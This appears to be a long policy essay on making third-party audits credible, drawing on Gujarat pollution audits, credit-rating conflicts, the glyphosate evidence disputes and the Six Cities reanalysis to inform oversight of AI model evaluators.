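Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, and that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day, but that would hardly explain why so many readings were just below the limit. Such a reading was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

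Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of plants just inside the particle limit when backchecks found 14% there.

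About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules were also polluting less. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

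Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases when a violation was below 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Honest verdicts on AI models may likewise change little if nobody acts on them.

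### Which change mattered most?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new rules mattered, because every plant under them got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues offer some weaker evidence. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in 2010, with no such jump at the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently backchecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too.

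They also argue that each part would probably fail alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some risk of a backcheck. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory bill would have to skimp on tests.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from reduced pollution. They followed the reform for only two years and warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

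### The part Gujarat left out

In 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. It needed the High Court's permission to change the scheme, so the changes took effect only in 2015. Plants now pay a set fee, and neither they nor officials can choose the auditor, because software assigns one.

The on-site rechecks had not begun by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the evaluation. Officials were reading the audit reports instead, which won't catch a plausible number that nobody measured. They gave no reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat therefore adopted a combination the experiment never tested. Random assignment may well have helped by itself, but nobody can assume the 80% fall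 in false reports carried over.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. Unlike Gujarat, they had no existing audit system or court order to build on. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment and bar auditors with family or financial ties to a project. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, and it isn't clear how that fits with random assignment. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but repeat measurements aren't among its listed duties.

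### Why a credit rating is worth buying

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA at the top down to default. Rating agencies originally sold these opinions to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

In the 1930s American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Later rules used ratings to decide how much capital brokers and insurers had to hold against a bond. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that a high rating could therefore increase demand for a bond even if it gave no accurate information about the borrower. To find out how much investors valued the information itself, the paper had to study markets from before these rules.

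Legally requiring AI audits could have a similar effect. Companies would need the certificate whether or not anyone believed it, so an evaluator that lost its credibility could still keep its customers.

### Rating shopping

An issuer can ask several agencies what rating they would give, then pay for and publish only the best one, so investors never see the lower ratings. This practice, called rating shopping, distorts published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one grade. The published rating will then be too high by about 0.56 grades on average if the issuer picks the better of two opinions, and by about 0.85 grades if it picks the best of three.

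Agencies that know issuers shop around also have a reason to be lenient. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) modeled both the shopping and the leniency mathematically. In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value, or when they expect to lose little from a damaged reputation. Both conditions are more likely in a boom.

In the model, two competing agencies served investors less well than a monopoly following the same rating policy, because an issuer could shop between them. Bolton and colleagues proposed making issuers pay before they learn the rating and publishing every rating an agency produces. If the model is right, licensing more AI evaluators could lower standards while companies can still choose among them and hide the results they dislike.

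### What changed when S&P charged issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that the two agencies gave to the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

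The sample covered corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy or in companies' finances can't easily explain the result. S&P's ratings rose only on bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had stronger reasons to want a better grade.

Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The study is strong evidence that payment affected ratings, but the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before. The effect is also much too small to explain, by itself, what happened to mortgage securities three decades later.

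### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layers absorbed the first losses, so rating agencies gave most of the top ones AAA ratings. Banks then repackaged some of the lower layers into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and obtained AAA ratings for much of those too. A few large banks brought the agencies a lot of this business. If one agency refused an AAA rating, a bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount in their warning about AI evaluators.

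The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Former employees told the commission that managers emphasized revenue and market share more after Moody's became a separately listed company in 2000.

Bad forecasts could have produced many of these errors without any corruption. The agencies had little data on the newer kinds of risky loan, and they underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But a finding by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, is hard to explain by ignorance alone. Within one agency, the team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that rated new ones, which was closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. He, Qian and Strahan also found that mortgage securities from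 large issuers lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers, which is consistent with agencies favouring their biggest customers.

Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the agencies' record, pointing out that lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted more often over ten years than higher-rated ones. The ratings were therefore informative about relative risk, but banks and regulators also relied on them to judge how safe a security was. A correct ranking did little to help a bank that had set aside almost no capital against an AAA security that then lost much of its value. An AI evaluator could likewise rank five models correctly from safest to most dangerous and still pass one that nobody should release.

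### The reputation defence

Rating agencies have long argued that cheating would ruin them, because issuers pay for ratings only if investors trust them. The economists Cole and Cooley formalize this argument and call the concern about issuers paying largely "a distraction". They think regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more to distort them.

Investors may also want inflated ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who want more income but face capital rules benefit when a risky bond counts as a safe one. If this draft study is right, having AI customers or insurers pay for evaluations wouldn't guarantee honest ones, because they may want a pass almost as much as the developer does.

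But regulation can't be the whole explanation. S&P and Moody's were rating the same bonds under the same regulations in the 1970s, and S&P's ratings still rose when it started charging issuers. Regulation makes a high rating valuable, and an issuer that pays for its own rating can reward the agency that gives it a high one.

Damage to their reputations was also a slow and weak punishment for the rating agencies. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017, when many of the securities were more than a decade old. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still produce more than 90% of the ratings outstanding in the United States.

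### Reforms since the crisis

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three agencies agreed on changes that resembled the remedy in Bolton's model. The agencies would charge for their initial review of a mortgage security even if the issuer chose a competitor, and would disclose which deals they had reviewed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services an agency could sell to its clients and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more power over the agencies. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, though state insurance regulators and many investment funds still use them.

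The Senate had voted for something much closer to the Gujarat experiment, an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned an agency to produce the first rating of each complex security. In the final law, Congress instead asked the SEC to study the idea and let it decide whether to act. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never adopted an assignment system. The European Union made issuers of some repackaged securities change agencies every four years, which limits how long an issuer can stay with one agency but still lets it choose the next.

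### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical case can help show why choosing the evaluator and checking its work matter. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model should fail, and is deciding whether to pass it anyway. Let *F* be the future profit it expects to lose by reporting the failure, *p* the chance that someone catches a false pass, and *C* the cost of getting caught. An evaluator that cares only about money gains from the false pass when *F* is greater than *p* × *C*.

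The evaluator expects $10 million in future profit from the company. An honest fail verdict would raise the chance of losing that work by 60 percentage points, so *F* is $6 million. If the evaluator lies, it has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost it $40 million in lost clients and legal penalties. The expected cost of lying is therefore $2 million, and the net gain is $4 million.

Random assignment reduces *F* because the company no longer awards the next contract. The company might still complain to whoever does, so suppose that an honest fail raises the chance of losing future work by only five percentage points. *F* then falls to $500,000.

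Backchecks raise *p*, the chance that a false pass is caught. If another evaluator repeats 20% of assessments and spots 90% of the false passes among them, *p* rises from 5% to about 22%, and the expected cost of issuing a false pass rises to $8.8 million.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a small evaluator with only $10 million to lose, perhaps because it could close and reopen under another name.

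| Arrangement | *F* | Chance of getting caught | Gain from a false pass if *C* is $40 million | Gain if *C* is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, no backchecks | $6 million | 5% | +$4 million | +$5.5 million |
| Random assignment only | $0.5 million | 5% | −$1.5 million | 0 |
| Backchecks only | $6 million | 22% | −$2.8 million | +$3.8 million |
| Both | $0.5 million | 22% | −$8.3 million | −$1.7 million |

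Either protection alone is enough to deter the large evaluator from lying, but the small one reliably loses by lying only when both are in place. This fits the argument that the parts of the Gujarat reform depended on one another.

Each negative figure is also roughly the size of the smallest bribe that would make lying worthwhile. With both protections, a company would have to offer the large evaluator more than $8.3 million. That is far less than the company could lose if failing the evaluation threatened a delay costing $500 million. Bribery is a crime, but a well-paid job for the lead evaluator could have a similar effect and be legal. Rules on job offers and shareholdings are therefore still needed, even with random assignment and backchecks.

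Most biased evaluators probably don't calculate this way. Psychological research discussed by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests may find it impossible to stay impartial, even if they mean to. The Gujarat results are encouraging because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But inventing a pollution reading is fairly deliberate, and an evaluator who sincerely gives a company the benefit of the doubt may respond less to the threat of a backcheck.

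### How well would backchecks work for AI?

A pollution reading is cheap to repeat and easy to interpret. Another team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, and the law sets the limit. Some AI tests are almost as easy to check. A second evaluator could rerun an automated hacking test on the same version of a model, or read the logs to see whether the first evaluator missed any cheating. That would at least establish that somebody had done the reported tests, since many of Gujarat's auditors apparently reported tests they had not done. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving part of a pooled fund for such replication, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

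Judgements about whether a model is safe enough are much harder to backcheck. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on one assessment, and another team could honestly reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose careful evaluators disagree about 30% of models. If 20% of assessments were backchecked, an honest evaluator would have a 6% chance of being contradicted on each assessment. That is a third of the 18% chance that a backcheck would expose a false pass in the earlier example, so a regulator that treated every contradiction as proof of cheating would punish many honest evaluators. Paying evaluators to agree with the backcheck would also encourage them to guess what their colleagues would say.

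Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they could all take the same readings. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and several already have agreements with the companies they would judge. Learning how a developer works takes time, so reassigning evaluators every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, but these would give evaluators more time to grow close to the company.

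Researchers can eventually check credit ratings against what happened, because borrowers either repay or default and there are thousands of rated bonds to compare. There are far fewer frontier models, and the worst harms evaluators worry about should be rare even if their verdicts are poor. An evaluator could therefore wrongly pass several dangerous models in a row and still appear to have made no mistakes.

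## Glyphosate and the disclosure of evidence

Rechecking whether a weedkiller causes cancer is much harder for a regulator than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. Feeding studies in rats take about two years, and manufacturers commission most of them, so outsiders depend on seeing the original data. In 2015 two expert bodies reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, partly because they had read different studies. Critics accused both of bias, and the dispute helped persuade the European Union to publish far more of the evidence behind its safety assessments.

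### Hazard, risk and two sets of studies

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, brings together outside scientists to judge whether things can cause cancer. In March 2015 its working group classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", its second-highest category. The group reported limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence of damage to DNA. The classification had no legal force of its own, but California used it to list glyphosate as a carcinogen, and American cancer patients cited it in lawsuits against Monsanto.

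The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on whether to keep a pesticide on the market. Manufacturers send their evidence to one member state, which writes a first assessment, and then EFSA and experts from the other states review it. For glyphosate, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the health assessment. In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. All but one of the national experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal data showed that it caused cancer, according to EFSA's *Glyphosate*.

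The difference between hazard and risk can't fully explain the glyphosate dispute. A common explanation, which Lincoln Daily News carried a week later, is that IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk, but EFSA also reached a conclusion on hazard, and its answer to much the same question differed from IARC's. A hazard can cause harm at some dose, while risk is how likely the harm is at the doses people actually encounter. IARC's categories reflect how strong the evidence is, so processed meat and plutonium are both in the top one. AI evaluators can misunderstand each other in the same way, since a hacking test with the safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a risk report estimates how likely anyone is to misuse it.

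IARC and the EU's reviewers used different evidence. IARC accepts only studies that the public can read, so for the companies' feeding studies it relied mostly on summaries that regulators had published years earlier. The EU's reviewers read the companies' original reports, including five valid studies that IARC had not considered. Some of those five also showed more tumours at higher doses, so the extra studies didn't simply outweigh the worrying ones.

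Much of the disagreement was over statistics. In a typical feeding study, researchers give groups of animals no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose or a high dose. Suppose each group has 50 mice, and the numbers with a rare tumour are 0, 0, 1 and 3. If glyphosate had no effect, all three tumours would fall in the high-dose group rather than the undosed one about 12% of the time, so the difference between those two groups isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. A test for a rising trend across all four groups gives about 2%, which is significant. IARC gave trends more weight than the EU's reviewers, who discounted them when no single group differed significantly from the undosed animals, when similar studies didn't show the same tumour, or when the increase appeared only at very high doses.

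Both approaches are defensible. Researchers look for many kinds of tumour in each study, so some trends will appear by chance, but comparing pairs of groups can easily miss a real effect on a rare tumour. The BfR later rechecked the companies' data and kept its conclusion, although it acknowledged significant tumour increases in seven of 12 animal studies, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *Commission claims of EU agencies thorough scrutiny of glyphosate data*.

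The human evidence was also mixed. Several studies found that people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, were more likely to have used glyphosate than people without it. The Agricultural Health Study, which has followed American pesticide users since the 1990s, found no such link. IARC thought the studies that found a link were credible enough to count as limited evidence. Most of the EU's experts gave more weight to the Agricultural Health Study, although it had only 92 cases of the disease at the time.

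IARC assessed both pure glyphosate and the products farmers spray, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself. According to Food Safety News' *EFSA finds glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in humans* (2015), some products had damaged DNA in tests, but EFSA suggested that other ingredients were probably the cause and left member states to look into those products.

Neither the EU's nor IARC's wider record shows it always favouring one side. Of the 53 pesticides both have classified, the EU was stricter on 14. IARC (2018) told its governing councils that it had put about half of the roughly 1,000 substances and other agents it had evaluated in its "not classifiable" group.

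### The attacks on IARC

Monsanto obtained a draft of IARC's chapter on animal studies through the American lawsuits. Reuters' *WHO cancer agency edited “non-carcinogenic” findings from its glyphosate report* (2017) compared the draft with the published chapter and found ten significant changes. Each one deleted a conclusion that glyphosate did not cause tumours, or replaced it with a neutral or opposite one. None of the 16 working group members Reuters contacted would say who had made the changes or why.

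IARC answered that the working group had revised the text together at its eight-day meeting. Most of the changes concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the group thought gave too little data to be checked. That is a good explanation for six of the ten changes, for which the final chapter gives this reason. It doesn't explain why the group recalculated the results of two mouse studies and found them statistically significant. Readers can check the new calculations but can't see the discussion that led the group to add them.

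IARC keeps drafts confidential to protect its scientists from interested parties, and they did need protection. Le Monde reported that Monsanto's law firm sent letters telling the non-American members to hand over all their files on the review. Some experts also had to testify in the American cases, according to IARC (2017). GMWatch's *IARC rebuts House committee criticisms about glyphosate cancer warning* says that two members of the US House of Representatives threatened to end federal support for the agency, which had received more than $48 million since 1985. But besides withholding its own drafts, IARC cautioned its scientists against releasing documents that people had requested under American freedom-of-information laws, according to Scientific American's *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents*.

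Critics also accused Christopher Portier, an American statistician, of swaying the result. He worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, and later advised a law firm involved in the glyphosate lawsuits. IARC published his link to the group two months before the meeting and invited him as a specialist, so he could speak but could not help write the evaluation or vote on it. IARC said it knew of no contract with the lawyers at the time. Charles Jameson, who chaired the subgroup on animal studies, became an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. Although taking such work afterwards doesn't prove bias at the meeting, IARC's rules covered existing interests but not the prospect of future work. The prospect of a job offer creates the same problem for AI evaluators.

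IARC's insistence on public evidence also kept its working group from using newer data from the Agricultural Health Study that showed no link with cancer. The group's chair, Aaron Blair, knew of the data, but they were unpublished. IARC says the results matched earlier ones that the group had considered, and Blair testified that they did not change his opinion. Still, a rule that evidence must be public can exclude sound evidence, and American officials have since tried to use such a rule against air-pollution research.

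### The text copied into the German assessment

In 2019 members of the European Parliament published an investigation they had commissioned into whether the BfR had written its own assessment. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, used software to compare the German text with the manufacturers' application. In the chapters on published health studies, they classed 50.1% of the text as plagiarism. The BfR had copied all 58 of the application's reliability ratings for these studies and presented them as its own. It rated no published study of glyphosate as both relevant and reliable.

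The BfR copied even more in the chapters on the companies' own studies (81.4%), but Weber and Burtscher-Schaden did not count this as plagiarism because the BfR had told readers what it was doing and clearly marked its own comments. They found that the BfR had also copied its explanation of how it assessed the published studies, so readers who looked up the BfR's method found the manufacturers' description of their own.

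The BfR replied that it had independently written about 90% of the decisive chapter in a separate volume and had reassessed the cancer evidence itself, according to Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019). It also argued that regulators commonly reuse an applicant's text after checking it, which seems to be true. GMWatch's *Rapporteur Member States routinely lift text from industry applications without indicating source* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster BR24 examined 25 EU pesticide assessments and found that many national authorities had reused applicants' text. But Germany's environment agency, which wrote a different part of the glyphosate assessment, copied only 2.5% of its text on published studies.

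Burtscher-Schaden worked for an environmental group and had made the accusation before, but anyone can repeat the comparison of the two texts. The comparison can't show whether the copying changed the verdict. Readers had no way to tell whether an official had pasted in a rating after carefully checking it and agreeing, or without checking it at all. The epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser accused the BfR of scientific falsification for passages that the manufacturers had actually written. Almost all the undeclared copying was in the chapters on published studies, which covered the research on non-Hodgkin lymphoma that IARC had counted as evidence of cancer in people.

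### The retracted safety review

The American lawsuits also forced Monsanto to hand over internal emails. In one from 2015, William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, suggested that the company write a paper itself and have outside experts "edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that this was how Monsanto had handled a review published in 2000 under the names of Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans.

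The emails became public in 2017, but *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* did not retract the review until November 2025. By then other publications had cited it 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, said nobody had complained to him directly until the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes wrote to the journal in July 2025.

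Van den Berg wrote that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being credited as authors. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, says in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, said the paper's acknowledgements had adequately described the company's help.

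In July 2026, 66 scientists and others called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg identified no scientific error, and that the omitted studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have seen them. Williams's medical school had looked into the ghostwriting allegation in 2017 and found no evidence for it. Ten of the 66 declared interests such as consulting work related to glyphosate.

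Borgert and colleagues are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. But readers treated the review as the judgement of three outsiders, and the emails are a good reason to doubt that it was. They also cite later papers that agreed with the review. A Monsanto scientist co-wrote one of these, and the journal that published another had to correct it because its authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. The regulators' assessments that Borgert and colleagues cite are much better support.

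EFSA's *Statement regarding the EU assessment of glyphosate and the so-called “Monsanto papers”* (2017) had already said that ghostwriting would not change its conclusion. The 2000 review and another paper named in the emails were two of about 700 toxicology references, and EFSA's experts had the original studies. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers the underlying data, since an expert who can read the original study has little need for a summary that someone else may have slanted. But the public could not read most of those studies at the time, so it had to trust EFSA's account of them.

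### The court ruling and the new EU rules

EFSA had refused requests for some of the companies' studies. Anthony Tweedale had asked for two toxicity studies that were central to setting the safe daily intake. Four members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods and results of 12 unpublished cancer studies, according to the lawyer Lisa Burchi. On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals.

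European law gives the public a strong right to information about emissions into the environment, which a company's commercial interests can't override. The court reasoned that farmers release glyphosate into the environment in normal use and that residues remain in plants, water and food, as Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate* explains. The public's right therefore covered information about how glyphosate could affect the environment as well as how much of it farmers released. This reasoning would be hard to apply to an AI model, which isn't a substance released into the environment.

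The EU was already changing its law. In 2017 more than a million people had signed a petition to ban glyphosate and make pesticide assessments rely on published studies. The resulting transparency regulation, which has applied to new applications since 27 March 2021, leaves companies to commission and pay for most studies but makes three main changes:

- Before a study for an application begins, the company must register its title, purpose, laboratory and dates with EFSA. Laboratories in the EU must report it too. If a company submits an unregistered study or leaves out a registered one without a good reason, it can face a delay of at least six months.
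- EFSA publishes the studies once it accepts an application as valid, and invites comments while its assessment is still under way.
- A company can ask to keep only certain kinds of information confidential, such as its manufacturing process, and must show that disclosure could significantly harm it. EFSA decides.

Registration addresses selective submission, which publication alone can't prevent. A company could run four studies, submit the two most favourable and publish both in full. In 2023, the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén reported that companies had submitted 35 studies on brain development to American regulators but had not given nine of them to EU authorities. The researchers could spot these omissions only because the American regulators had the studies. The same comparison could not have revealed a study that a company had kept from everyone.

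### What the extra disclosure changed

The renewal of glyphosate's approval in 2023 was not a proper test of the new rules, because the manufacturers had applied in June 2020, about nine months before the registration requirement took effect. Even so, the process was more open than in 2015. Four countries shared the first assessment, the companies put their studies online, and the authorities published drafts along the way. EFSA calls it the most comprehensive and transparent pesticide assessment that it and the member states have ever carried out.

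The verdict stayed much the same. The European Chemicals Agency again found in 2022 that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen, and in July 2023 EFSA identified no "critical areas of concern", though it listed gaps in the data. Member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the European Commission renewed the approval for ten years. Environmental groups challenged the decision in court, arguing partly that the authorities had wrongly dismissed independent research. A later renewal would be a better test, because manufacturers would have to register new studies from the start.

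Disclosure let outsiders check the companies' work. In 2021 Siegfried Knasmüller and Armen Nersesyan, of the Medical University of Vienna, assessed 53 company studies that campaigners had obtained from EFSA on whether glyphosate damages DNA. They judged only two fully reliable and 34 unreliable. A campaign group commissioned their report, and regulators still concluded that glyphosate did not damage DNA. But the two sides could now dispute the design of particular experiments, which is more useful than arguing about whether EFSA is trustworthy.

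Disclosing the evidence could not settle how much weight to give a trend in rare tumours, or whether to trust people's memories of what they sprayed years earlier. Experts who had read the same data still disagreed about both. The most damaging revelations came from lawsuits, without which outsiders would probably not have seen Monsanto's emails or IARC's draft, because the EU's rules cover neither private correspondence nor the drafts of an international agency. A company could still secretly write a review, though regulators who have the underlying studies would have less reason to rely on it.

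### Disclosure when the test itself is sensitive

Publishing a hacking test, such as the NSA's classified benchmark, could help attackers and make the test's later results unreliable, whereas publishing a rat study doesn't change glyphosate's effects on rats. The EU's rules would need changes before they could work for AI, some parts more than others.

| EU rule | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
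|---|---|---|
| Register each study before it starts | Register outside evaluations, and any internal test that a company will cite to justify a release | Developers run huge numbers of routine tests, so somebody must define which ones count |
| Publish the full study | Publish the model version, tools, number of attempts, scores and a few harmless examples | Readers can't check whether the hidden questions were any good |
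| EFSA decides what stays confidential | A public body decides, with security and the secrecy of test questions as additional grounds | The body needs technical staff and the legal power to overrule a company |

Registration is the easiest part to copy. An entry could name the model, the evaluator and the purpose of the test without revealing the test questions. If a company tried three evaluators and announced only the most favourable result, the register would still list the other two evaluations. A register that also recorded changes would have shown that Anthropic dropped METR's check on how it divided its computing power, even if METR had not disclosed it.

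The confidentiality rule would change more. Anthropic itself decides whether a disputed passage falls into a category it may remove. A public body could judge confidentiality claims without publishing the passages, and could set a date for reconsidering each claim, since information that would help competitors today may be harmless in two years. Security is rarely a reason to hide who wrote a passage. An evaluator could use a developer's description of its own safeguards if the report labels it as the developer's text, as the BfR did with the company studies.

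An evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of its test questions, a short code computed from the test file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. After retiring the test, the evaluator could release the file, and anyone could confirm that it was the one used for the original verdict. This would show that nobody had rewritten the test, but not that the test was well designed. It also wouldn't work for questions about biological weapons that may never be safe to release.

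Other qualified people would have to read those in confidence. The EU's experts did this with the glyphosate studies in 2015, but it did little to persuade people who already distrusted the experts. It might help to include someone the critics trust. IARC let a Monsanto observer attend its meeting in Lyon and read the drafts. Monsanto still attacked the verdict, but its observer said the meeting had followed IARC's rules.

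## Peer review under attack in air-pollution and climate science

In the 1990s American companies demanded the confidential medical data behind new limits on air pollution. The researchers let an outside team reanalyse the data in private, and it confirmed their main results. Two decades later the EPA tried to give such studies less weight because the public still couldn't see the data. In climate science, hundreds of experts could comment on a draft report in 2006. Several questioned a false claim about Himalayan glaciers, but it stayed in the final report.

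### The Six Cities study

In the mid-1970s Harvard researchers began following 8,111 adults in six cities in the north-eastern and midwestern United States. They reported in 1993 that death rates, adjusted for smoking and other differences, were 26% higher in the city with the most fine particles than in the city with the fewest. Two years later a study of 552,138 adults recruited by the American Cancer Society found death rates 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted.

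The EPA relied partly on these two studies in 1997, when it set its first limits on fine particles. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010) gives the official estimate that partial compliance would cost $6.3 billion a year and prevent 20,000 deaths. Arnett, writing for a think tank that opposes much regulation, put the true cost at $70 billion a year or more.

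Critics had scientific objections as well as financial ones. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, so adjusting for it imperfectly might produce a 26% difference in deaths. Some thought the researchers had not properly accounted for second-hand smoke or lack of exercise. Others pointed out that the pollution measurements covered only one to nine years, although people had been breathing the air for decades.

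Industry and members of Congress argued that taxpayers had funded the research and should be able to see the data. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and removing the names wouldn't have kept that promise, because in a small town a date of death and an age can identify someone. Congress passed a law in 1998 opening data from federally funded research to public requests, but the White House budget office wrote the detailed rules to exclude private medical information.

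### How the reanalysis worked

In April 1997 a Harvard dean, James Ware, asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent check of the Harvard Six Cities Study. HEI is a Massachusetts research organisation that the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund. The American Cancer Society later agreed to include its own data in the check. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the arrangements in unusual detail.

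HEI first appointed nine scientists to choose and supervise the reanalysis team. It ruled out anyone affiliated with the two studies, but people who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits could serve if HEI thought they were open-minded. In June 1997 it held a workshop where 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, discussed what a reanalysis should test. A separate board with members from industry, government and campaign groups commented on the plans. Critics could therefore propose tests before anyone knew which side the results would help.

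Thirteen teams applied. The supervising panel considered whether applicants had worked closely with the original researchers, done research to support a position on the limits, or helped write the EPA's scientific review. It picked a team from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement that gave the team complete access to the data but required it to work on a secure computer system, protect participants' identities, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments alongside the results, but took no part in the analysis. HEI presented the plan for public comment that April, and a new group of reviewers examined the finished work.

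### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first tried to reproduce the published figures. Auditors checked samples of the original records and found a few errors, including some participants wrongly left out, but correcting these made little difference. The estimated increase in deaths went from 26% to 28% for the Six Cities study and from 17% to 18% for the Cancer Society study. The auditors couldn't check the Cancer Society study's pollution measurements, so the team built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

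The team then tested whether other reasonable methods would give a different answer. Adding information on exercise, lung function and marital status changed little. Other tests weakened the link:

- In the Cancer Society study, it shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities.
- It also shrank when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning coal and oil, which had its own link with deaths.
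- In the Six Cities study, it fell substantially when the team took account of the decline in particle levels over the years, though it remained statistically significant.

The team also found that the link tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school. HEI's reviewers agreed that the association was fairly robust, but warned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths. They also thought some adjustments for neighbouring cities might have been too strong.

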